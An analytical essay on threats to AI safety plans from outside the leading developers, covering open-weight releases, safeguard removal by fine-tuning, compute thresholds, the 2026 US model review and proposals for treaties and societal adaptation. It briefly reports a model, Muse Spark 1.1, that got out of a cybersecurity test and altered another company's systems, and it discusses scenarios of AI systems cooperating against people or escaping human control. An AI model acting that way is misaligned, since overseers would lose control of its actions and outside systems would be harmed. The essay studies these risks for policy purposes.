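# Threats to AI safety plans from outside the leading AI companies

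## How safety plans depend on a few developers

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most plans for keeping those models safe rely on the same companies to do the work. These companies are usually called frontier developers, and the clearest examples at the end of 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, protect them from theft and watch for customers who misuse them. Governments in Europe and the United States have largely based their own rules on this work.

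Relying on a few developers is practical because a regulator can watch ten firms far more easily than ten thousand. But dangerous capabilities could also emerge in a model that anyone can download, through an inexpensive modification of an existing model, on computers that nobody monitors, or at a company in another industry. A plan that relies on a few developers may not cover any of these cases. How much that matters depends on what the developers do and who the rules require to do it.

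### What a developer controls

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses how much computing it takes to set them. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on its own servers. Customers send requests over the internet, and every exchange passes through machines the developer runs.

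Control starts before release, with tests for dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, excerpts policies from OpenAI and other companies. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology when it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, the company requires safeguards even during development. Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, because a weak result may only mean that they used a poor prompt or the wrong tools.

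*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists three layers of safeguards that closed developers combine: training interventions, content classifiers and the enforcement of use policies. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that read requests and answers and block what the model should have refused but did not. To enforce use policies, staff look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. If a user gets around these safeguards, the developer may notice, change the filters the same day or, as a last resort, withdraw the model. All of this depends on keeping the weights secure, because a thief who copied them would escape every safeguard except the refusals trained into the model.

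Publishing a model's weights has the same effect on control as losing them, though developers do it on purpose and often for good reasons. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. (People often call these models "open source", but most such releases leave out the training data and code needed to rebuild the model.) A company can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can reverse the release. Tse and colleagues tried to adapt a general risk framework to open-weight models and found that many of its protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Their account is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself. The other is Concordia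 AI, which works on AI safety and governance.

Users can also change an open-weight model, mainly by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small dataset at a small fraction of the original cost. A university might fine-tune a downloaded model to work in a language that the large companies neglect. Someone else might use the same procedure to train out the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident, as has happened with harmless, commonly used datasets, and that one person can share a stripped model with any number of others. They add that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so the risk from those models comes mostly from well-resourced groups.

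Despite these risks, open-weight models have benefits. Outside researchers can inspect them directly, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and cyber defenders can adapt them without a supplier's permission. Both small and large firms release open-weight models. OpenAI, for example, released two reasoning models of this kind in August 2025 (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

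### What the companies have promised

Most frontier developers have written down what safety measures they will take and when. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It found nine elements that recur across the policies. The table gives METR's count for each element and, in the last column, what would remain of that element after a developer published the model's weights.

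| Element | Policies with it, of 12 | After publication of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Useful only for deciding on release beforehand |
| Tests that draw out full capability | 7 | Useful beforehand, if testers also try fine-tuning |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Later tests can warn people but cannot lead to a recall |
| Security for the weights | 11 | No purpose left for that model |
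| Deployment safeguards | 12 | Only what training put into the model, and users can remove it |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Too late |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Applies to the next model |
| Accountability | 12 | Unchanged, though the developer sees little of what happens |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | Unchanged |

Four elements each appear in at least eleven of the twelve policies: security for the weights, deployment safeguards, accountability and policy updates. Publishing the weights undoes the first two, and the other two do little by themselves to stop misuse of a model that is already released. That leaves the work done before release, which varies more between policies.

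METR's list is also short. It leaves out Mistral of France and three Chinese developers of well-known open-weight models, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, though companies that are not on the list may still run tests. Nor does being on the list prove that a company keeps its word. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced series of open-weight models without a public assessment against its own framework. They concluded that a model one company considers too dangerous to publish can be published by another with minimal evaluation.

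A model released by an outside developer can also prompt a leading company to weaken its safeguards, because several companies' safety policies allow for this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), names six companies that consider the risk of their models relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They look at marginal risk, which is the harm a model adds to what people could do without it. Suppose a filter stops a closed model from helping with a certain kind of hacking. If a rival's model gives the same help with no filter, attackers will use the rival's, and the filter will prevent very little harm while still getting in the way of legitimate customers. GovAI concludes that a company in this position may decide to lower its mitigations.

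The reasoning is sound for a single company, provided the rival's model really is equivalent and the same attackers can get it. It works less well when every company follows it, because the least careful release then sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI tried to limit this problem in the April 2025 version of its policy, which AiNews quotes. It wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", but only after rigorously confirming that the risks had changed.

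Anthropic has gone further in making its promises depend on what others do. The third version of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped an earlier commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the company's argument that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Anthropic therefore turned a demanding level of security for model weights into a recommendation for the whole industry. It did not lower any mitigation already in place, and it undertook to match competitors' mitigations where these are more effective and cost about the same, so the clauses about competitors can strengthen safeguards as well as weaken them. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, still has an appendix on such commitments. What a careful developer does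 now depends partly on companies it has no influence over.

### Laws that look for large training runs

Most legislators who wanted to regulate frontier models chose which ones to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The amount above which a law applies is called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*). The Act also covers open-weight models. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, asks for safety measures before release whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Özcan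 and colleagues observe that the Code allows for the difficulty of monitoring a model once its weights are published, and relies instead on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

California's SB 53, a state law of 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which must also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a commentary from Model Republic, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both base their requirements on the companies' own evaluations and frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve company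 frameworks against 65 criteria, describes a general trend in legislation toward using these frameworks to hold companies accountable. This approach gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also makes their gaps part of the law, presumably including the clauses about rivals.

The United States has no such federal threshold in force. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements, with a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

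A rough calculation shows why compute looked like a good thing to monitor. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would take a single chip about 7,900 years. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips, which draw tens of megawatts. Few organisations can buy that many, and a data centre that size is hard to hide. Reaching the European threshold in three months would take about 3,200 chips, which is still a large purchase but one that many more companies could afford.

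*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that compute thresholds don't reliably pick out the right models to regulate. Its example is SB 1047, an earlier California bill with the same 10^26 threshold. No research had found that models above the threshold were especially likely to be dangerous. The figure was a rough proxy, meant to capture the generation after GPT-4. Shortly after the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came largely from reinforcement learning and from the computing time the model spends thinking about each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

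Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can measure training compute cleanly. Does the total include the computing used to produce synthetic training data, or a failed run that had to be restarted? If a developer uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold, does the law apply to the new model? Different states may answer these questions differently, and companies will have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

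Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI companies instead of individual models. A law would apply to any business that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, or on compute, and would cover its activities as a whole. These include matters that can't be judged from a model's properties, such as how a firm handles secret research methods or watches for sabotage by its own staff. American regulators already supervise firms in financial services and insurance this way, because risky products in those sectors change too quickly to regulate one at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the rules to apply to five to ten firms in the United States.

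I think entity-based regulation is a real improvement on a compute threshold alone for the companies it covers. A trigger based on a developer's spending would have covered o1-mini because OpenAI made it. But the proposal rests on the premise that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and that only a few organisations can build them. A small firm that reached a dangerous capability by fine-tuning another developer's model would fall outside an entity-based law, just as it falls outside the search for giant training runs. SB 53 already goes partway towards entity-based regulation by testing a developer's revenue as well as its compute.

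### A federal review that stops at closed models

The newest American oversight measure is a voluntary review of models before release, which Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic alarmed officials two months earlier when it announced a limited release of Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose partners who will use it early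 to protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

Its focus is narrower than that of earlier testing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, already had voluntary agreements with major developers that covered biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones. A model that posed only biological risks would not meet the new definition.

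The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. That distinction came with the detailed framework, which the White House showed to large technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the next day. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state news agency report that draws on American coverage, adds that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, probably those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would go to the government for testing. Open-weight models might be reviewed later if their capabilities leapt ahead. These details come from unnamed people who knew the plan. The White House did not intend to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026), and had still not done so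 by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that open-source developers largely missed the preview.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) traces the exemption for open-weight models partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign aimed to stop restrictions that some officials had floated on Chinese open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the campaign went too far. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got out of a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. By the exemption's logic, that version would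 need no review, even though publishing its weights would let more people modify it.

The usual reply is that testing an open model achieves little, since users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes, and no government could enforce a ban on a model that failed. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a few platforms, such as Hugging Face, or run them on the servers of large cloud companies, and that American law can reach both. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more sceptical. He argues in an interview for Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that once capable models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable ones from malicious actors elsewhere. MacCarthy concedes much of this, because he calls jurisdiction the real obstacle and looks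 to an agreement with China. But he has the stronger case on testing, because officials can examine an open-weight model before publication just as they can a closed one, and the result matters more when nobody can reverse the decision to publish.

Without a federal review, testing open-weight models is left to the people who publish them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones. It proposes other evaluation approaches and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the paper's criteria, labelled PE1–4, and most met none.

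The researchers proposed these criteria themselves, so developers could hardly have been expected to follow them, and a low score is not evidence that a model is dangerous. Counting by family also gives a minor model as much weight as a leading one. The result still suggests that open-weight models do not regularly get the kind of examination a closed model gets from its developer.

### Five assumptions

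Company policies, compute thresholds, entity-based regulation and the White House review all depend on the same few assumptions about where dangerous capabilities come from and who can control them.

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first at a few known developers. Company thresholds work only if the companies that have them are the ones that cross them, and the federal review expects developers to come forward with their models.

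2. The developer keeps control of the model after release. Monitoring, account bans, new filters and withdrawal all require that users reach the model through its maker's service.

3. Safeguards last. A company that judges a model safe to release because it refuses dangerous requests is counting on the refusals to be there next month, in whatever version people are then using.

4. Dangerous training needs large, visible computing sites. Compute thresholds depend on this directly. A spending trigger depends on the closely related belief that dangerous training is expensive.

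5. The leaders' head start is long enough to be useful. Early access for trusted partners helps to protect a power grid only if the partners can find and fix its weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model.

The fifth assumption concerns time, and it can fail while the other four hold. Society's adaptation window is the time it has to prepare between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability without safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. Whether that is long enough depends on the task. Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks, but stockpiling vaccines takes years. What a leading developer gains by slowing down also depends on this assumption.

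### Four outside routes

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way around such a plan. It immediately ends the developer's control over the model and lets anyone try to remove its safeguards. But it does not undermine the fourth assumption. Training a frontier model requires a large site, so a government with authority over that site could in principle act before the weights are published.

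Cheap retraining makes that somewhat less reassuring. Besides fine-tuning, it includes distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A group that starts from another company's model or its outputs benefits from much of the original investment, and may never do a training run large enough to cross a compute threshold. Closed models can be distilled too, because their developers have to show customers the outputs.

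Hardware affects the fourth assumption most directly. Chips improve and get cheaper, and better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability, a trend known as algorithmic progress. Decentralised training would go further by spreading a single run over many machines linked by ordinary internet connections. The 32,000 chips in the earlier calculation are easy to find in one building but would be much harder to spot if they were spread across several hundred places and mixed in with other equipment.

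Dangerous capabilities can also come from other sectors, which is the least familiar route. Software that lets a model run code or open files can make it more dangerous, and firms that have never trained a model can write such software. Biological design tools are AI models trained on data such as protein or genome sequences to predict or design them. They are often made by university laboratories or drug companies with no frontier safety policy. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal excludes narrow systems, those built for specific tasks. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, does mention biological design tools in its policy, but acknowledges that less research exists on how to evaluate them or reduce their risks.

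## Arguments that a careful leader is not enough

Anthropic's strategy is an example of a plan that starts with a careful leader. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explains it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under this plan, a leading company develops good safeguards and publishes them, and its rivals adopt them, partly because they want to hire the same people. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead.

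A careful leader could plausibly influence companies that compete with it for engineers, customers and press coverage. It would have much less influence over a group that wants none of those things, and one such group might be enough to do great harm.

### Many able builders

Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, considers a scenario in which a very large number of people can build dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can build a safe version. AGI means AI that performs about as well as people across all kinds of mental work. Bergal thinks this scenario is particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI, and if progress depends more on software than on computing power. It is also more likely if individuals can soon afford much more computing power while unsafe AGI needs only a modest extension of known methods, and if organisations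 are bad at keeping their software secret, either because their security is weak or because someone is willing to extort it from their researchers.

A variation in the same post applies more directly to a careful leader. In it, someone builds safe AGI first, but that AGI cannot protect the world from the unsafe AGI that others build soon after.

Bergal presented all this as an intuition based on machine learning in 2020, when small teams were reproducing large organisations' results with far fewer resources. The secrecy condition still looks realistic, since leads at the frontier are short. The software condition looks less realistic, because training a frontier model still takes an enormous amount of computing power.

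In a comment on Bergal's post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found it plausible that an actor who could build unsafe AGI would do so with a probability of about 0.01 on average. If *n* actors each make that choice independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 5% for 5 actors and about 63% for 100.

The formula also implies that one careful company can do little by itself when there are many actors. If one of the 100 actors cuts its own chance to zero, the total falls from 63.4% to 63.0%. If five leading companies do the same, it falls to 61.5%. If there were only five actors, one company's caution would remove about a fifth of the risk.

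The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that each actor's risk is independent. Shah justified such a low figure by pointing to laws and widespread knowledge of the danger, perhaps after a frightening accident. These would affect all actors at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that shared restraint works and nobody builds unsafe AGI, and a 10% chance that it fails and each actor has a 10% chance of building it. The average risk is still 1% per actor, but the chance that at least one of them builds it cannot exceed 10%, whereas with independent risks it would approach 100% as the number of actors grew.

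| Able builders | Chance of at least one unsafe build, if independent | Chance with shared restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

When actors share restraint, adding more of them soon makes almost no difference, and the outcome depends on whether the restraint holds. This partly supports Amodei, who objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. A leader who helps bring about a good law or a strong norm could achieve far more than the 0.4 percentage points it gains by behaving well itself.

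Differences between actors, by contrast, raise the risk. If 99 actors would never build unsafe AGI and one certainly would, the average chance per actor is again 1%, but disaster is certain. The actor most likely to build unsafe AGI is also the least likely to copy a leader's good practices. One person who replied to Shah had met two people who considered building AGI an important goal, and one of them said he was "prepared to walk over bodies" to do it. The commenter admitted that two people were probably not a representative sample.

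Another commenter doubted that there would ever be 100 actors able to build AGI. The commenter expected that once a couple of actors could build it, one of them probably would, and things would quickly get much better or much worse. If so, the leaders' conduct matters a great deal after all. The commenter allowed for two exceptions. A large stock of computing hardware might already exist when the method became known, or a policy might delay AGI for some time while the number of people able to build it grew. A ban that worked for a few years and then failed could therefore leave more people able to build AGI than there were at the start.

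It is also unclear whether a single unsafe system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. One reader imagined a first AGI that cost $10 billion to deploy, alongside a hundred slightly weaker systems at $100 million each and a million weaker ones at $10,000 each. Together, the weaker systems would be more powerful than the strongest one. Someone else answered that AI systems might cooperate with one another against people, in which case the weaker systems would not protect anyone. The formula gives the chance that someone builds a first unsafe system, but the harm it would do depends on what other AI systems exist at the time.

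### A small group with a new method

Most of these scenarios assume that the number of capable AI developers grows gradually. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI might work if it learned the way a brain does, thinks the number could jump from almost none to tens of thousands (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He expects that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never reach superintelligence, or AI much better than people at essentially everything. Instead, he expects someone to find a different and far more efficient learning algorithm.

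Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed fairly little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with brains of that one design have invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that nobody has found yet.

Byrnes then guesses that training a human-level system with such a method might take about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, which he puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP, some 500 times below the European threshold. A single gaming graphics card might be enough, though he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common type of AI chip. Going from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. AI 2027,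 a forecast that starts from language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

Byrnes thinks the step is so short because the new method would not learn mainly by imitating human text. He compares it with AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to go far beyond it. The new AI might go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run. Its developers might never release a weaker version that could alert anyone. A careful group with a large lead and excellent secrecy could slow down to run tests, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best.

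If he is right, a frontier developer's tests and safeguards would apply to the wrong systems. Even if each of 10,000 capable groups had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of building an unsafe system, the chance that at least one of them would do so would again be about 63%, assuming the groups' chances are independent.

A long reply to the essay accepts that a new method may exist but disputes that it would arrive without warning. A weak version should come first, and people would probably combine it with language models to get useful results early. It would also work on a huge cluster before it worked on a gaming card. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on such a card, someone with a much larger cluster will have trained a system that automates big parts of AI research. A well-resourced developer would then be first, and outsiders would have to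 catch up.

The same commenter argues that the comparison with board games counts against Byrnes. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. The commenter estimates from data on AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more computing. That is a small increase for the AI industry but a large one for someone with one graphics card.

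Other readers of *Foom and Doom 1* questioned the idea of a hidden, simple method. One pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models, match it but don't clearly beat it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that all these designs may share the same flaw. In a further comment, a reader accepted that today's methods are far from the limits of efficiency, but thought that only intuition supported the claim about a small group getting there suddenly.

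One commenter argued that cheap training is still worth taking seriously, because a human lifetime of learning may correspond to about 3 × 10^23 operations. That much computing cost around $200,000 when the commenter wrote, and might cost $30,000 five years later. Many more groups can now afford experiments on that scale.

Language models have improved a lot since Byrnes wrote, which makes his prediction that they will stall harder to defend. His argument can work without that prediction, because he allows that language models might themselves discover the new method. But the companies with the best models would then probably discover it first. These objections weaken the claim that there would be no warning more than the claim that cheap methods exist. A cheap method would still be a problem if a large company found it first and it then leaked.

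### What governments could lose

If voluntary caution isn't enough, governments could try to stop dangerous training everywhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI regards superintelligence built with present methods as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and verify each other's compliance.

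The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. It would rule out another training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, an open-weight model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research into better training methods.

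These limits fit together fairly well. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22, so somebody could run a small training project secretly but not a large one. Byrnes's new method would be small enough to train secretly. Ten H100s could do 2 × 10^22 operations in about two months. That run would legally require approval, but it would not need a facility that inspectors visit. The treaty's only real protection against such a project would be its restrictions on research, but Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results.

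Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They want so many countries in it because those left out could catch up. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

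In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks what could make such a treaty impossible later. He co-wrote the treaty proposal, so he is examining a plan he favours. He is concerned with "catastrophically dangerous" models, which he defines broadly to include any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, help substantially in building another model that would, or be modified to do either.

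He argues that governments would have to prevent these models from being trained, because containing them afterwards is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it may take only a few. There is also no known way for one country to prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model. Normal training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

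Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures in controlling hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | None |
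| Erosion of the compute threshold | None | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | Algorithmic progress; new methods and greater use of computing at run time |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | None | None | Development; release; release of models that can survive on their own |
| Loss of political feasibility | Influence of AI companies; refusal of verification; weak enforcement | Public dependence on AI; geopolitical change | None |

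The worst ratings mostly concern knowledge and software, which people can copy. A government can repair a broken inspection system or rebuild its will to enforce a treaty, but it cannot make researchers forget a more efficient way to train models. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so any fixed threshold would become less effective over time. Eight of the other pathways could also lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, which could in turn lead to its release.

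These ratings are one researcher's judgement about one kind of treaty. Barnett accepts that his measures would be less useful to governments that would accept much less certainty, such as those that rely on legal liability or on companies' reports of their own tests. He also says that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early, for example by tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated in a few places. That advice is reasonable for measures that impose little burden. It would be a much weaker argument for burdensome restrictions, because the same uncertainty means that a given restriction might be unnecessary or too late.

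Both outsiders and frontier companies contribute to the problem Barnett describes. The companies publish research on distributed training and are racing to automate AI research. A careful leader could at least avoid adding to the pathways that Barnett thinks nobody can reverse.

### What leaders gain from the same progress

Cheaper training helps the leaders too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes between an access effect, which lets more people reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get more from a given budget. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A company with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a much better model.

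In one model, performance depends on how much a developer invests and how efficiently chips and algorithms turn that money into performance. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader spends $1 billion, an outsider spends $1 million, and efficiency improves tenfold every year. After three years, the outsider can train what the leader trains today. But by then the leader can train what would cost $1 trillion today, so it is still just as far ahead.

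Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will generally find dangerous capabilities first. This supports the common practice of watching the leaders most closely, at least for a time. Their lead may even grow, because large companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret. It may shrink when performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, once a model recognises handwritten digits almost perfectly, a better one gains very little and everyone else can catch up.

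A leading company's advantage does not make an outsider's model less dangerous. If a model is capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after the leader has built a better one. The leader's advantage protects other people only if the leader can use it to defend them.

In cybersecurity, a stronger model can often defend against attackers with weaker ones, because it can find weaknesses in software before they do and its owner can run many more copies of it. This may not hold in biology, where Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Defence also has practical drawbacks. A defensive AI might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person, and protecting people from manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages.

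Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers' lead could shrink if they put safety ahead of new capabilities. A company that decides its newest model is uncontrollable can't safely use it for defence, and meanwhile falling costs make similar models affordable to others. A careful leader may therefore have to choose between slowing down and staying far enough ahead to protect everyone else.

### Adapting to what will spread

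Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that if a capability is going to spread anyway, society can use the time before it does. She is arguing against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep AI that could enable catastrophic attacks away from malicious people indefinitely, by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

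Helen Toner bases her objection on the difference between watching the frontier and restricting a fixed capability. The most advanced model at any time needs an enormous computing cluster, which governments can find. But the cost of reaching a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, keeps falling. She compares this with an imaginary world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. Inspectors would first watch enrichment plants, and eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

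The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls have required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They were enforceable partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for frontier training, but restricting them does little to control an older capability that runs on a laptop.

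Toner proposes using the adaptation window, which she calls the adaptation buffer, to strengthen defenses. Operators of water systems or power grids could use the newest models to improve their security. Health agencies could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make an attack harder even if the attacker had a capable model. Toner also supports limited delays in releasing models and better forecasts of what is coming, because both give people more time to prepare.

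Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. By this definition, a city that secures its water system has adapted even if it has no influence over any AI company.

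Adaptation has a major advantage over the other plans because it works whoever builds the dangerous model, but it can still fail if there is too little time. Toner says she would not like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, and notes that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience adapting to dangerous tools, but none adapting to machines that act on their own and are more capable than they are. This limit on her argument explains much of her apparent disagreement with Barnett. Both expect any fixed capability to become cheap, but he worries most about systems that could escape human control, where a single failure might be final, while she mainly discusses attacks that a prepared society could prevent or survive. In Byrnes's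 scenario, society would have almost no time to adapt to either threat.

### Anthropic's delay as a test

In November 2026 Anthropic gave an unusually clear example of restraint by one leader. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The company wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. He called it very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

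The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Eli Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He also notes that Anthropic did not stop its research and development. Its staff and existing models could keep looking for better methods while the next large training run was delayed.

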